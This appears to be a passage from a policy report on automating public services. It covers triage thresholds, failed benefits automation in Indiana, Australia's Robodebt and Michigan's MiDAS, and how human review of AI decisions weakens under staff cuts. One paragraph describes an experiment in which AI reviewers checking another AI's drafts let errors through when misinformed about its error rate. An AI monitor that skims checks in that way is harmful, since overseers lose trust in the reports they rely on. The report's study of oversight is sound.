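In one example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of asking for service unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. Their true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tool ranks them perfectly. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests. If staff can serve 40 people, that leaves ten slots empty, and the best policy is to flag the top 60. If staff can serve only ten, the best policy is to flag the top 30.

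The gain from changing how many people are flagged varies a lot. If each score is the chance that a person needs the service, then with 40 slots, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the number of people in need who get served from 21 to 26. With ten slots, flagging 30 instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. A manager might instead try to match requests to capacity. With ten slots, this would mean flagging nobody, since ten people ask without being flagged, and only five of those served would need the service.

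In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit available from the best one. When each model used its best threshold, one that ranked patients slightly less accurately overall could do up to 22.8% better than a more accurate one. A tool's usefulness depends on how well it ranks people near the threshold the service will use.

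These results assume that staff take requests in random order, which is roughly what happens in a phone queue. If staff can take the highest-scoring cases first, the threshold matters much less. In the 1,000-contact example, the sensitive setting would reach about 41 urgent cases, because staff would start with the same 154 people whom the stricter setting flags. Sorting the queue may be a better first step than moving the threshold. Chan, Han and colleagues find that their approach still works when providers partly or fully prioritise by score.

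Their measure counts the people in need who get served but not what happens to the rest. Under the stricter setting, the service tells ten urgent callers that they are not urgent, and some may stop seeking help. The service would also have 46 unused slots. If staff gave these to unflagged people at random, they would find about half an urgent case on average. They would probably find more by keeping the slots for people who call back because they feel worse.

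### Who the tools miss

An average can hide a group for whom triage fails. Suppose ten of the 50 urgent callers have limited English or a speech impairment. The stricter setting could catch 34 of the other 40 (85%) but only six of these ten (60%), and its overall rate would still be 80%. Ten cases are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the gap, so the organisation would need to collect more cases from that group or test the tool with recorded calls.

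In 2019 a technology officer in Seattle's city government warned the fire department that using AI on medical calls could introduce bias related to accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including sharing the plans with the public, but little came of them, The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports. Experts have since called for the city to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation. Nobody has published data that show whether the software misses callers in these groups more often.

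AI can also help some of the same people. Several 911 centres use live translation, and CISA reports that it lets call-takers in New Orleans and elsewhere process calls that need translation 70% faster than with an outside interpreter. Limbic Access brought in more patients from minority groups. But a caller's words may not show how serious the problem is. A person having a heart attack may complain of nausea and tiredness, and a frightened or confused caller may play down the problem. A dispatcher can hear breathlessness or ask a neighbour to take the phone.

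A service can protect these callers by sending uncertain cases to staff, as New Orleans does with any answer other than "yes". It could hand over calls with long silences, repeated misunderstandings or a request for an interpreter, whatever the score. These handovers use up scarce slots. If 30 of the 1,000 contacts triggered such a rule, staff would still have room for all 30 under the stricter setting, but under the sensitive setting they would already have more flagged cases than they could handle.

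## Automating benefits casework

Someone on benefits may deal with the same office for years, applying, proving their income, reporting changes, and proving it all again when the office reviews the claim. Governments short of money have tried to take the caseworker out of this process. Research, court judgments and official inquiries document attempts in Indiana, Australia and Michigan in detail. All three used software far simpler than a language model.

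### The tasks in a benefits case

A caseworker does at least five jobs, and software can take over part of each.

| Task | What software can do | What a good caseworker also does |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Explain the rules and report the status of a claim | Notice that the caller has asked about the wrong benefit |
| Collecting documents | Receive, read and file them | Ring about a missing page, or accept another proof |
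| Deciding eligibility | Apply income limits to confirmed figures | Query a figure that doesn't fit the household |
| Recertifying (checking that someone still qualifies) | Search records and send renewal forms | Chase a family that hasn't replied |
| Pursuing debts | Compare records and calculate what a person owes | Ask the employer, and drop a case that makes no sense |

Job descriptions often leave out the work in the last column, so managers who plan from them may assume nothing is lost when the caseworker goes.

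How safely an agency can automate a task depends on who a mistake harms. If software wrongly approves a claim after checking payroll records, the agency usually loses some money. If it wrongly refuses a claim, ends one or demands repayment, the claimant may be unable to pay the rent. Answering general questions is the easiest task to automate because an agency can test the answers, as auditors did with Canada's tax lines. Recertification did the most damage in Indiana, although it looks just as routine.

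### Indiana's remote system

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, set out to modernise the state's welfare system, which he described as full of errors, fraud and waste. Officials feared that close relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud, and one caseworker had colluded with members of a church to take $62,000. But Indiana's error rates for food aid were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan, according to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023).

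The state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. About 1,500 of the state welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, while the state kept the final say on eligibility. People applied online, faxed their documents and had an interview by phone, a system The Nation describes as "remote eligibility".

Previously, each caseworker had a list of families and guided them through the whole application. In IBM's system, software put each task into a statewide queue, and callers spoke to a different operator every time. A mistake that a caseworker might have corrected now often led to a denial, because staff treated it as a refusal to cooperate. Denial notices did not identify the mistake. Recipients also had to resubmit any documents that the old offices held only on paper.

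The call centres could not keep up, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Wu and Meyer cite a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who reports about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009. Some workers recommended denials early to make their processing times look better. One woman missed her phone interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she rang the call centre to explain. Her case comes from the state's lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had a reason to choose the worst examples.

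The system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. By then it covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and 48% of the state's caseload. The expansion stopped in January 2009 because the system performed poorly. At the end of that year the state cancelled the contract and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where people could again meet a caseworker.

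### Measuring what the system did

The unfinished rollout let Wu and Meyer compare counties that had the system with counties that never got it. They had records of nearly 3 million recipients of food stamps, cash aid for poor families with children, or Medicaid, which pays for health care.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the recession that began in late 2007 pushed more people to apply everywhere. Comparing the two groups of counties in 2009 would also mislead, because IBM's counties were poorer and more rural from the start. Wu and Meyer therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed:

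effect = (IBM counties after − IBM counties before) − (other counties after − other counties before)

Suppose enrolment starts at 100 in both groups, and a year later it is 95 in IBM's counties and 112 in the others. Enrolment in IBM's counties has fallen by only 5%, but without the system it would probably have risen to 112 as well. Since 95 is about 15% below 112, the estimated effect is a 15% drop. Wu and Meyer measured enrolment in logarithms, so they compared proportional changes in this way.

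Wu and Meyer assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without IBM. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' food-aid enrolment had moved together for 18 years before the change, and their unemployment trends were similar afterwards. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because these differed too much from the rest.

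| | Food aid | Cash aid | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between recertifications | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enrolment after one year | 15% lower | 24% lower | 4% lower |
| Average effect over three years | 10.1% lower | 19.0% lower | 2.8% lower |
| Four years after the system ended | 3% lower, possibly by chance | No difference | 2% lower |

The food-aid results barely changed when Wu and Meyer left out counties hit by floods in 2008 or added border counties in neighbouring states. They also compared Indiana with a "synthetic" Indiana, a weighted mix of other states whose food-aid enrolment had matched Indiana's, and found a statewide gap of about 10% at its widest. That is roughly what one would expect from a system that covered half the caseload. They found no significant effect on enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not run.

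The Medicaid figures are less certain, because the drop could have been due to chance once Wu and Meyer allowed for shocks shared by counties that switched at the same time. The 2% gap four years after the system ended is therefore only suggestive, but it is still a reason not to assume that people come back once an agency removes a bad system.

Wu and Meyer measured the combined effect of all the changes, including the loss of personal caseworkers, outsourcing, stricter treatment of mistakes and overwhelmed phone lines. Their results don't show how a well-run remote service would have performed. By 2016 every US state offered online applications, call centres or phone interviews for food aid, so remote service alone need not cause a collapse like Indiana's.

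### Who lost their benefits

Enrolment fell most in cash aid, partly because its recipients had to prove their eligibility most often. Wu and Meyer followed people who were on all three programmes when the system arrived. Over three years, these people's enrolment fell by 11.5% in cash aid and 4.2% in food aid but hardly at all in Medicaid. Because the comparison covers the same people, the differences came mainly from the programmes' recertification demands, rather than from cash aid recipients being poorer on average than people on Medicaid and so perhaps less able to cope.

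The system's extra burden kept out applicants who needed help less, but it also pushed out existing recipients who needed it more. People entering food aid in IBM's counties had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison with other counties would predict, which suggests that better-off applicants gave up. People leaving it had incomes 7.9% lower than predicted and higher rates of disability. Wu and Meyer's explanation is that many first-time applicants need help only briefly, while the people who come up for renewal include those who depend on the programme most.

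An official who looked only at the average recipient would have missed this, because average incomes among those still on food aid fell by 2.8%, which makes the programme look better targeted.

Food-aid enrolment fell by a further 8.3 percentage points in counties with high poverty rates. Enrolment fell less in counties with high unemployment, perhaps because fewer recipients there had earnings to document.

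### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's welfare agency kept its offices and automated the search for overpayments. Since 2004 it had compared the earnings that recipients reported with tax records. The comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious because investigating the rest would have cost too much.

In 2015 the agency proposed checking every discrepancy back to 2010–11. It expected to contact recipients about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, almost 40 times the old number, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman. The agency had always asked recipients for their pay records, but if they couldn't supply them, staff could use legal powers to get the records from employers. Much of the saving came from staff no longer doing this.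 Glenn wrote that the project "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual, as reported in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017).

When a recipient did not reply or left gaps, the software filled in the missing income with an average. Suppose a student stays on an employer's books all year but works only in the summer, earning A$1,300 in each of ten fortnights. She receives benefits only in the other 16 fortnights, when she earns nothing and correctly reports no income. Suppose also that the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

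Her employer's tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, and the software divides this by 26 fortnights:

A$13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

It then treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits:

(A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175 overpaid per fortnight

Over 16 fortnights this comes to A$2,800, although she owes nothing. The agency at first automatically added a 10% recovery fee for people who did not respond, which would raise her bill to A$3,080.

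Averaging can also work in a recipient's favour. Someone on benefits all year who earns A$300 every other fortnight should lose A$75 in benefits in each of 13 fortnights, or A$975. Their average income is A$150 a fortnight, low enough that the software finds no overpayment. Averaging is accurate only when earnings are steady. The economist Peter Whiteford analysed data given to the later inquiry and found that almost no recipients who worked had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Students are especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Whiteford explains in Austaxpolicy.

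Glenn's report criticized the scheme's planning and its letters, which at first omitted the compliance team's phone number. But it concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it decided. That is a weak standard when the department has stopped collecting the information itself.

The root of the problem was the averaging rule, not the computers. Employees who had to follow the rule would have produced the same false debts more slowly. From July 2015, before the software was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies.

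### The savings behind Robodebt

The scheme began as a budget measure. Gizmodo Australia reported that the government designed it to help collect A$4.5 million in debt a day. Early in 2015, the department responsible for welfare policy warned that the plan might need a change in the law. The Cabinet proposal did not disclose that officials intended to use income averaging, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

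The Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised how far officials had gone to please ministers "on a quest for savings", and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. She also found that the ombudsman and three other oversight bodies had done nothing effective to stop the scheme.

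Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern work that the government had cut, including genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and more social workers. The commission also recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind their expected savings and give them to the finance department to test. An auditor could ask for the same documents before a government starts any AI project that it justifies by expected savings.

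By the time the government stopped relying on averaging alone, in November 2019, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action for about A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. He wrote that there were many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill as a result of such a death.

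Besides averaging, the agency used a related unlawful shortcut called income apportionment. The Federal Court ruled against it in 2025, which put more than A$4 billion in debts in question, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). Some of those debts were decades old.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency automated after years of financial trouble. The state had cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. In 2012 the agency laid off 400 full- and part-time staff, a third of its workforce, Bridge Magazine reports. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS,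 a $47 million computer system that handled claims and looked for fraud.

MiDAS used logic trees, which are fixed chains of yes-or-no rules. When the system flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to the appeals court judgment in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw). A lawyer for claimants told Bridge Magazine that one such answer was "I needed the money", in response to a question about why the person thought they were entitled to benefits.

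Many people did not know the agency had questioned their claims, some dating back to 2007, because it often posted its questions to online accounts they had stopped using. Michigan typically charged a penalty of four times the overpayment, plus interest. One woman's alleged overpayment of about $3,000 became a debt of more than $14,000, and she filed for bankruptcy after the agency took a quarter of each pay cheque. Michigan recorded 7,164 fraud cases in 2013, the year MiDAS started, and more than three times as many in each of the next two years, according to Bridge Magazine.

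MiDAS also spread income much as Robodebt did. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 early in one quarter and was then laid off. According to a federal lawsuit, the system spread that income over all 13 weeks, so he appeared to have earned about $724 a week while claiming benefits. He took his pay stubs and layoff notice to the agency's office three times without success, and the state kept his tax refund of about $8,500. It later returned everything.

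#### How often the findings were wrong

Most accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from the first batch of cases the state reviewed, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. The full review covered 62,784 cases whose claimants had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

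The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Wrongly finding fraud was still a serious mistake, because it brought the fourfold penalty. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, so it had some reason to be lenient with itself.

Findings that involved an investigator were reversed less often than those that did not, though the two groups contained different kinds of case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains the first 6,872 reversals from the agency's review of cases with staff involvement, which was then half finished. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Staff had looked at these cases, but the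 agency had not questioned the method.

#### The court cases

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle a federal lawsuit, it agreed in 2017 to review the cases, end income spreading and give people proper notice before collecting money. In August 2017, it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Compensation for the wider harm took much longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that wrongly accused claimants could seek money from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million, according to Michigan Public (2022). A court approved the settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. According to Carr, it covers about 3,000 people, or roughly one in 13 of the 40,000 accused.

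Claimants who sued individual officials did worse. In *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court ruled for two supervisors in 2023 because it was not clearly established that the forms and appeal procedures were legally inadequate. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The four remaining claimants had already finished receiving benefits when they were accused, and each had received some notice before losing money.

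### When no reply counts as an answer

In all three places, automation shifted work to the claimant and made a missing reply count against them.

| System | Work the claimant had to do | What could follow if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Send documents again, reach a call centre and attend a phone interview | A refused application or the end of benefits |
| Robodebt | Find pay records, sometimes for jobs from years before | A debt based on average income |
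| MiDAS | Notice a questionnaire in an online account and return it | A finding of fraud |

An agency saves staff time when it no longer has to find out the facts, but claimants take on the administrative burden. Those who cannot cope with the extra work lose money and are recorded as ineligible, indebted or dishonest, and the savings look larger than they are.

Some people don't reply because they no longer qualify. They may have found a job or moved to another state, and the agency eventually has to stop paying them. But Wu and Meyer cite studies indicating that many people who leave food aid are still eligible and missed a deadline. An agency can estimate the share still eligible in its own programme by phoning a few hundred people whose benefits ended because of a missing form.

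The number of checks matters as much as how hard each one is. Suppose an eligible person has a 5% chance of failing any one check because of a lost letter, an illness or a jammed phone line. With *n* checks a year, the chance of losing benefits at least once is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each check had an independent 5% chance of being missed, 5% of recipients would miss at least one in a year with one check, 9.8% with two and 46% with twelve. The real pattern would be less even, since the same people tend to miss every check, but a small burden still grows when an agency repeats it.

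An agency could instead have staff contact anyone who doesn't reply, and end benefits only when it has evidence that the person no longer qualifies. Agencies that have cut staff are unlikely to do this, though AI could make it cheaper.

### What carries over to language models

Robodebt and MiDAS were rule-based systems, and Indiana's consisted mostly of call centres, scanned documents and a task queue. A current language model could prevent some of their failures. It could answer calls at any hour, explain in plain words which document was missing, and detect from Grifka's pay stubs that his work had stopped.

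Michigan's review shows roughly how much AI could help. Among the first 6,872 reversals, 7.5% involved information that reached the agency after its decision, and a system that kept reading incoming documents could have caught those. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an AI calling claimants might have learned earlier. But 72% resulted from the agency's policy of averaging wages. A language model instructed to apply that policy would make the same mistake, unless its designers allowed it to object and someone read the objection.

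Language models also bring new problems. A faulty rule causes the same error in every case, so lawyers and auditors who find it in one file can look for it in the others. This is how averaging became the basis for claims by hundreds of thousands of people. A language model's errors may vary from case to case, which makes them harder to trace to a common cause. A model can also generate a clear and convincing explanation for a wrong decision, whereas MiDAS's notices obviously lacked an explanation. Some agencies already use AI to draft decisions on unemployment appeals and veterans' claims, and the value of those drafts depends on how well staff check them.

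The safest uses of AI reduce what an agency asks of claimants, for example by searching existing records to renew a claim without a form. An AI that finds discrepancies faster and sends more letters creates more work for claimants, even if it is highly accurate.

### New checks on Medicaid and food aid

US states now face a much larger version of this choice. A federal law of July 2025 requires states that have expanded Medicaid to start checking by 1 January 2027 that many adults work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. It also requires them to recertify these adults every six months instead of every year. On the 5% assumption, that change alone would nearly double the share of eligible people who lose coverage in a year.

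The law requires states to use payroll and other records first where they can. If the records aren't enough, the person gets a notice and has 30 days to respond. Someone with a regular employer may never have to do anything, but someone who cleans houses for cash or cares for a relative will probably have to send proof. The burden will therefore fall most on people with irregular work, much as it did with averaging.

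In 2018, Arkansas began requiring some Medicaid recipients to report work or other qualifying activities, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost coverage within months, and a federal court stopped the policy the next year.

States also face a financial penalty for errors in food aid. From October 2027, the 2025 law requires most states with payment error rates of 6% or more to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has until now paid in full. A state that distributes $2 billion a year would save $100 million by cutting its error rate from 9% to 7%. The law also raises the states' share of administrative costs from half to three-quarters from October 2026, so states must pay more for staff just as they need more of them.

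The error rate comes from audits of households that are receiving food aid, so a state that wrongly drops an eligible family does not raise its error rate and may lower it. Wu and Meyer found that overpayments in Indiana fell sharply compared with the rest of the country after 2008, while IBM's system was pushing poor and disabled people off the rolls. For overpayments, they could compare only whole states, so other causes may have contributed. A state that buys software to reduce errors could therefore lower its official error rate while causing harm that the rate does not count.

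So far, the AI that states offer claimants mostly handles the lowest-risk task, answering general questions. News From The States reports that Michigan has launched a chatbot that does this for unemployment insurance and is introducing a new platform with plain-language forms and stronger fraud protection. Michigan officials named reducing improper payments as a major goal for 2026. Texas's scripted bot has sent millions of replies, but that count doesn't show whether anyone got or kept a benefit as a result.

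States could measure a new system's effect on enrolment at low cost by introducing it county by county, in random order, and comparing counties that have it with those still waiting. They could also count people who lose benefits because of missing paperwork separately from those the agency finds ineligible. Wu and Meyer got nearly identical enrolment results from public county totals and from confidential individual records, so a state would not need the individual records. In Indiana's first 12 counties, the share of people receiving food aid fell by 10% within six months while it was rising in counties without the system. Officials watching monthly county totals could have seen most of that fall before they added the last 20 counties in May 2008.

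## Keeping human review effective with fewer staff

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rojas would let AI agents run without a person in the loop only if the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone around its systems. The agents would have minimal privileges, and the agency would monitor its networks and tools continuously.

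Rojas was talking about IT and security tools. His conditions limit the damage a faulty agent can do to a network, but they would not protect someone applying for food aid, which his department funds. A program that can only refuse applications has minimal privileges, but it could still refuse an eligible family, and network monitoring would not reveal the mistake.

Most rules on government AI rely on human review to catch such mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three forms of review. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results.

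The people best able to check benefits decisions are those who used to make them, so the cuts that lead an agency to automate also remove its best reviewers. AI also creates checking work. In a survey cited by the Roosevelt Institute, more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that AI can raise demand for review by senior staff while changing how much practice reviewers get on manual cases. If an office stops deciding cases by hand, it may eventually have no staff who know how to do so.

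### Minutes per case

Let *V* be the number of decisions that need review, *L* the minutes a proper review takes, and *C* the minutes reviewers have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Suppose an office makes 600 decisions a day and has 12 reviewers, each with six hours a day for checking. Together they have 12 × 6 × 60 = 4,320 minutes, or 7.2 minutes per decision. If half the reviewers leave, the rest have 3.6 minutes per decision.

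In one state cited in Chohlas-Wood (2026), *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, experienced food-aid caseworkers took under five minutes to check only a household's income and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. Nevada officials expect a person to need 10 to 30 minutes to review an AI-drafted ruling on an unemployment appeal. The table applies these times to the office with 600 decisions a day.

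| Type of check | Minutes per case | Cases 12 reviewers can check | Cases 6 reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food aid, income only | 5 | 600 | 432 |
| Food aid, broader check | 7.5 | 576 | 288 |
| AI-drafted appeal ruling | 10 to 30 | 144 to 432 | 72 to 216 |

In 3.6 minutes, a reviewer can compare one figure with a pay stub or confirm that a letter names the right person and benefit, but she cannot call an employer, read a long medical file, or ask the applicant about something missing from it.

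Halving the time can more than halve the errors found. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)

where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Suppose *k* is five minutes, a reviewer needs three minutes to open and read a file before she can search it, and 60 of the 600 decisions are wrong. With 7.2 minutes a case, she has 4.2 minutes to search, and the team finds 57% of the errors, or about 34. With 3.6 minutes she has 36 seconds, and the team finds 11%, or about 7.

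These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumed reading time. If reading took no time, the share found would fall only from 76% to 51%. An office can time its own reviewers to see which assumption is more accurate.

*Flow-by-Flow* notes that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. After the cut, the office in this example would record 7 errors a day instead of 34, and its managers might conclude that the AI had improved.

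### Automation bias

Reviewers with enough time can still miss errors, because people tend to accept a machine's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. Many benefits systems also make correcting a draft harder than approving it. If approving takes one click and rejecting means writing a new decision, the software encourages approval.

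*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects pathology assessments. AI advice improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make participants give in to wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the consequences worse when they did. The time limits in such experiments can be very short, as in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where people had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. These results therefore apply only loosely to a reviewer who has several minutes and a case file.

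The evidence for automation bias is also weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine that did used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Experienced caseworkers should therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest, unless managers judge them mainly on how many cases they close, which gives them the same incentive to rush.

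Reviewers also need to know how often the AI is wrong. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking financial briefs drafted by another AI. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but it is a good reason to tell staff the measured error rate instead of a supplier's claim.

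### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can buy a faulty tool, answer critics by pointing to the person who signs each decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

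Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Some evidence suggests that human review sometimes works. Michigan later reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings that involved an investigator than of those its computer made alone, though the two sets of cases differed. But its staff also let through many findings based on averaged wages, which supports Green.

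A weak reviewer may still be better than none. Someone with the authority to stop a payment error or a wrong refusal will sometimes do so, and requiring a reviewer makes automation more expensive, which discourages careless projects. These are good reasons to keep the requirement, but meeting it doesn't prove that a system is safe.

Green's demand for evidence could also delay a useful service while people go without help. But testing reviewers costs little. An agency can put 50 drafts with known errors into the normal queue, without telling reviewers which they are, and count how many they catch. If they catch 20, the true catch rate is probably between 26% and 55%, which means reviewers are missing about half the errors or more. The agency must remove the planted drafts before they affect anyone.

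### Nevada's drafted appeal decisions

Nevada turned to AI because it had thousands of unemployment appeals and had "only got so many appeals referees", as an official told Route Fifty (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025). In 2024 the state still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state approved a contract with Google that August and hoped to start soon.

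The tool took much longer to become accurate than officials expected. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director said it had fixed both problems, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. By March 2026, the project had used about $1.1 million of its $2.6 million budget and was weeks from launch, but the emergency backlog that prompted it had already subsided without the tool. A later opinion piece, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as in use and objects that claimants cannot opt out.

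The expected time savings are uncertain. The AI drafts a ruling in five minutes and a person reviews it for 10 to 30 minutes, so each ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool could therefore slow down simple appeals. It could save a lot of time on complex ones, but only if half an hour is enough to check a case that would otherwise take hours. A critic quoted by Windows Central said the state would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory".

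An important strength of Nevada's design is that a referee holds the hearing before the AI drafts anything and must sign the ruling. Having heard the witnesses, the referee can notice when a draft misstates the evidence, which someone who sees only a summary cannot do.

The contract requires at least 90% of the drafts to be correct in the referees' judgement. The state can check whether review is working by comparing the error rate in its tests with the share of drafts that referees change. If one draft in ten is wrong but referees change only two in 100, they are signing about eight wrong rulings in every 100. These errors matter more in Nevada because a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement with its own, as Fordham IPLJ (2024) explains. Legal-aid lawyers told Gizmodo that an invented fact in a ruling could undermine a later court challenge.

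### The dispute over veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has had to review far more decisions with fewer people. Its backlog of disability claims fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to about 70,000 in August 2026, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026). The benefits administration had added 7,300 claims processors before January 2025, and much of the early drop in the backlog came as they finished training. It has since lost 2,400.

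The VA also automated much of the preparation with a tool called Automated Decision Support, which gathers evidence from a veteran's file and summarises it for the employee who decides the claim. A VA official told Congress in April 2026 that the tool "will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). At that time, the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025.

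#### Are errors rising?

At that hearing, the official said that accuracy was over 94%, and a Democratic congressman replied that it was 83.31%. Both figures came from the VA, but the higher one counts each medical issue separately, while the lower one counts a claim as wrong if any part of it is wrong. If errors occur independently, 94% accuracy on each issue means about 83% accuracy on claims with three issues (0.94³ ≈ 0.83). The lower figure is more useful to a veteran because it reflects how many claims contain an error, about one in six.

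NOTUS reports that the accuracy of VA claims has improved from about 79% in 2024, but the number of claims with errors may still have grown if the VA is completing more of them. At 79% accuracy, 21,000 of every 100,000 claims have errors. At 83%, the VA would reach the same number after completing about 124,000 claims. So lawyers who say they see more mistakes and officials who say accuracy has risen could both be right.

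The VA's accuracy figures may also be too high. An official in its inspector general's office told NOTUS that her auditors find more errors than the VA does, because the VA's reviewers use a limited checklist. Each month a specialist reviews three to five random claims from each rater, according to The War Horse. That is 36 to 60 a year, too few to reliably detect a rater who gets 3% of claims wrong.

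#### Pressure on the reviewers

VA staff must meet production targets or risk dismissal. The VA raised the quota for its most experienced appeals attorneys from three decisions a week to four, leaving them a quarter less time per decision. In a survey commissioned by the attorneys' union, 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. Unhappy members were probably more likely to respond, but the quota is not in dispute. A lawyer for veterans told NOTUS that some staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve."

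Jason Anderson, a former rater, told The War Horse that the tool helped him process more claims but was "hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026) reported similar complaints from employees, who said the tool's mistakes could lead to delayed or denied benefits.

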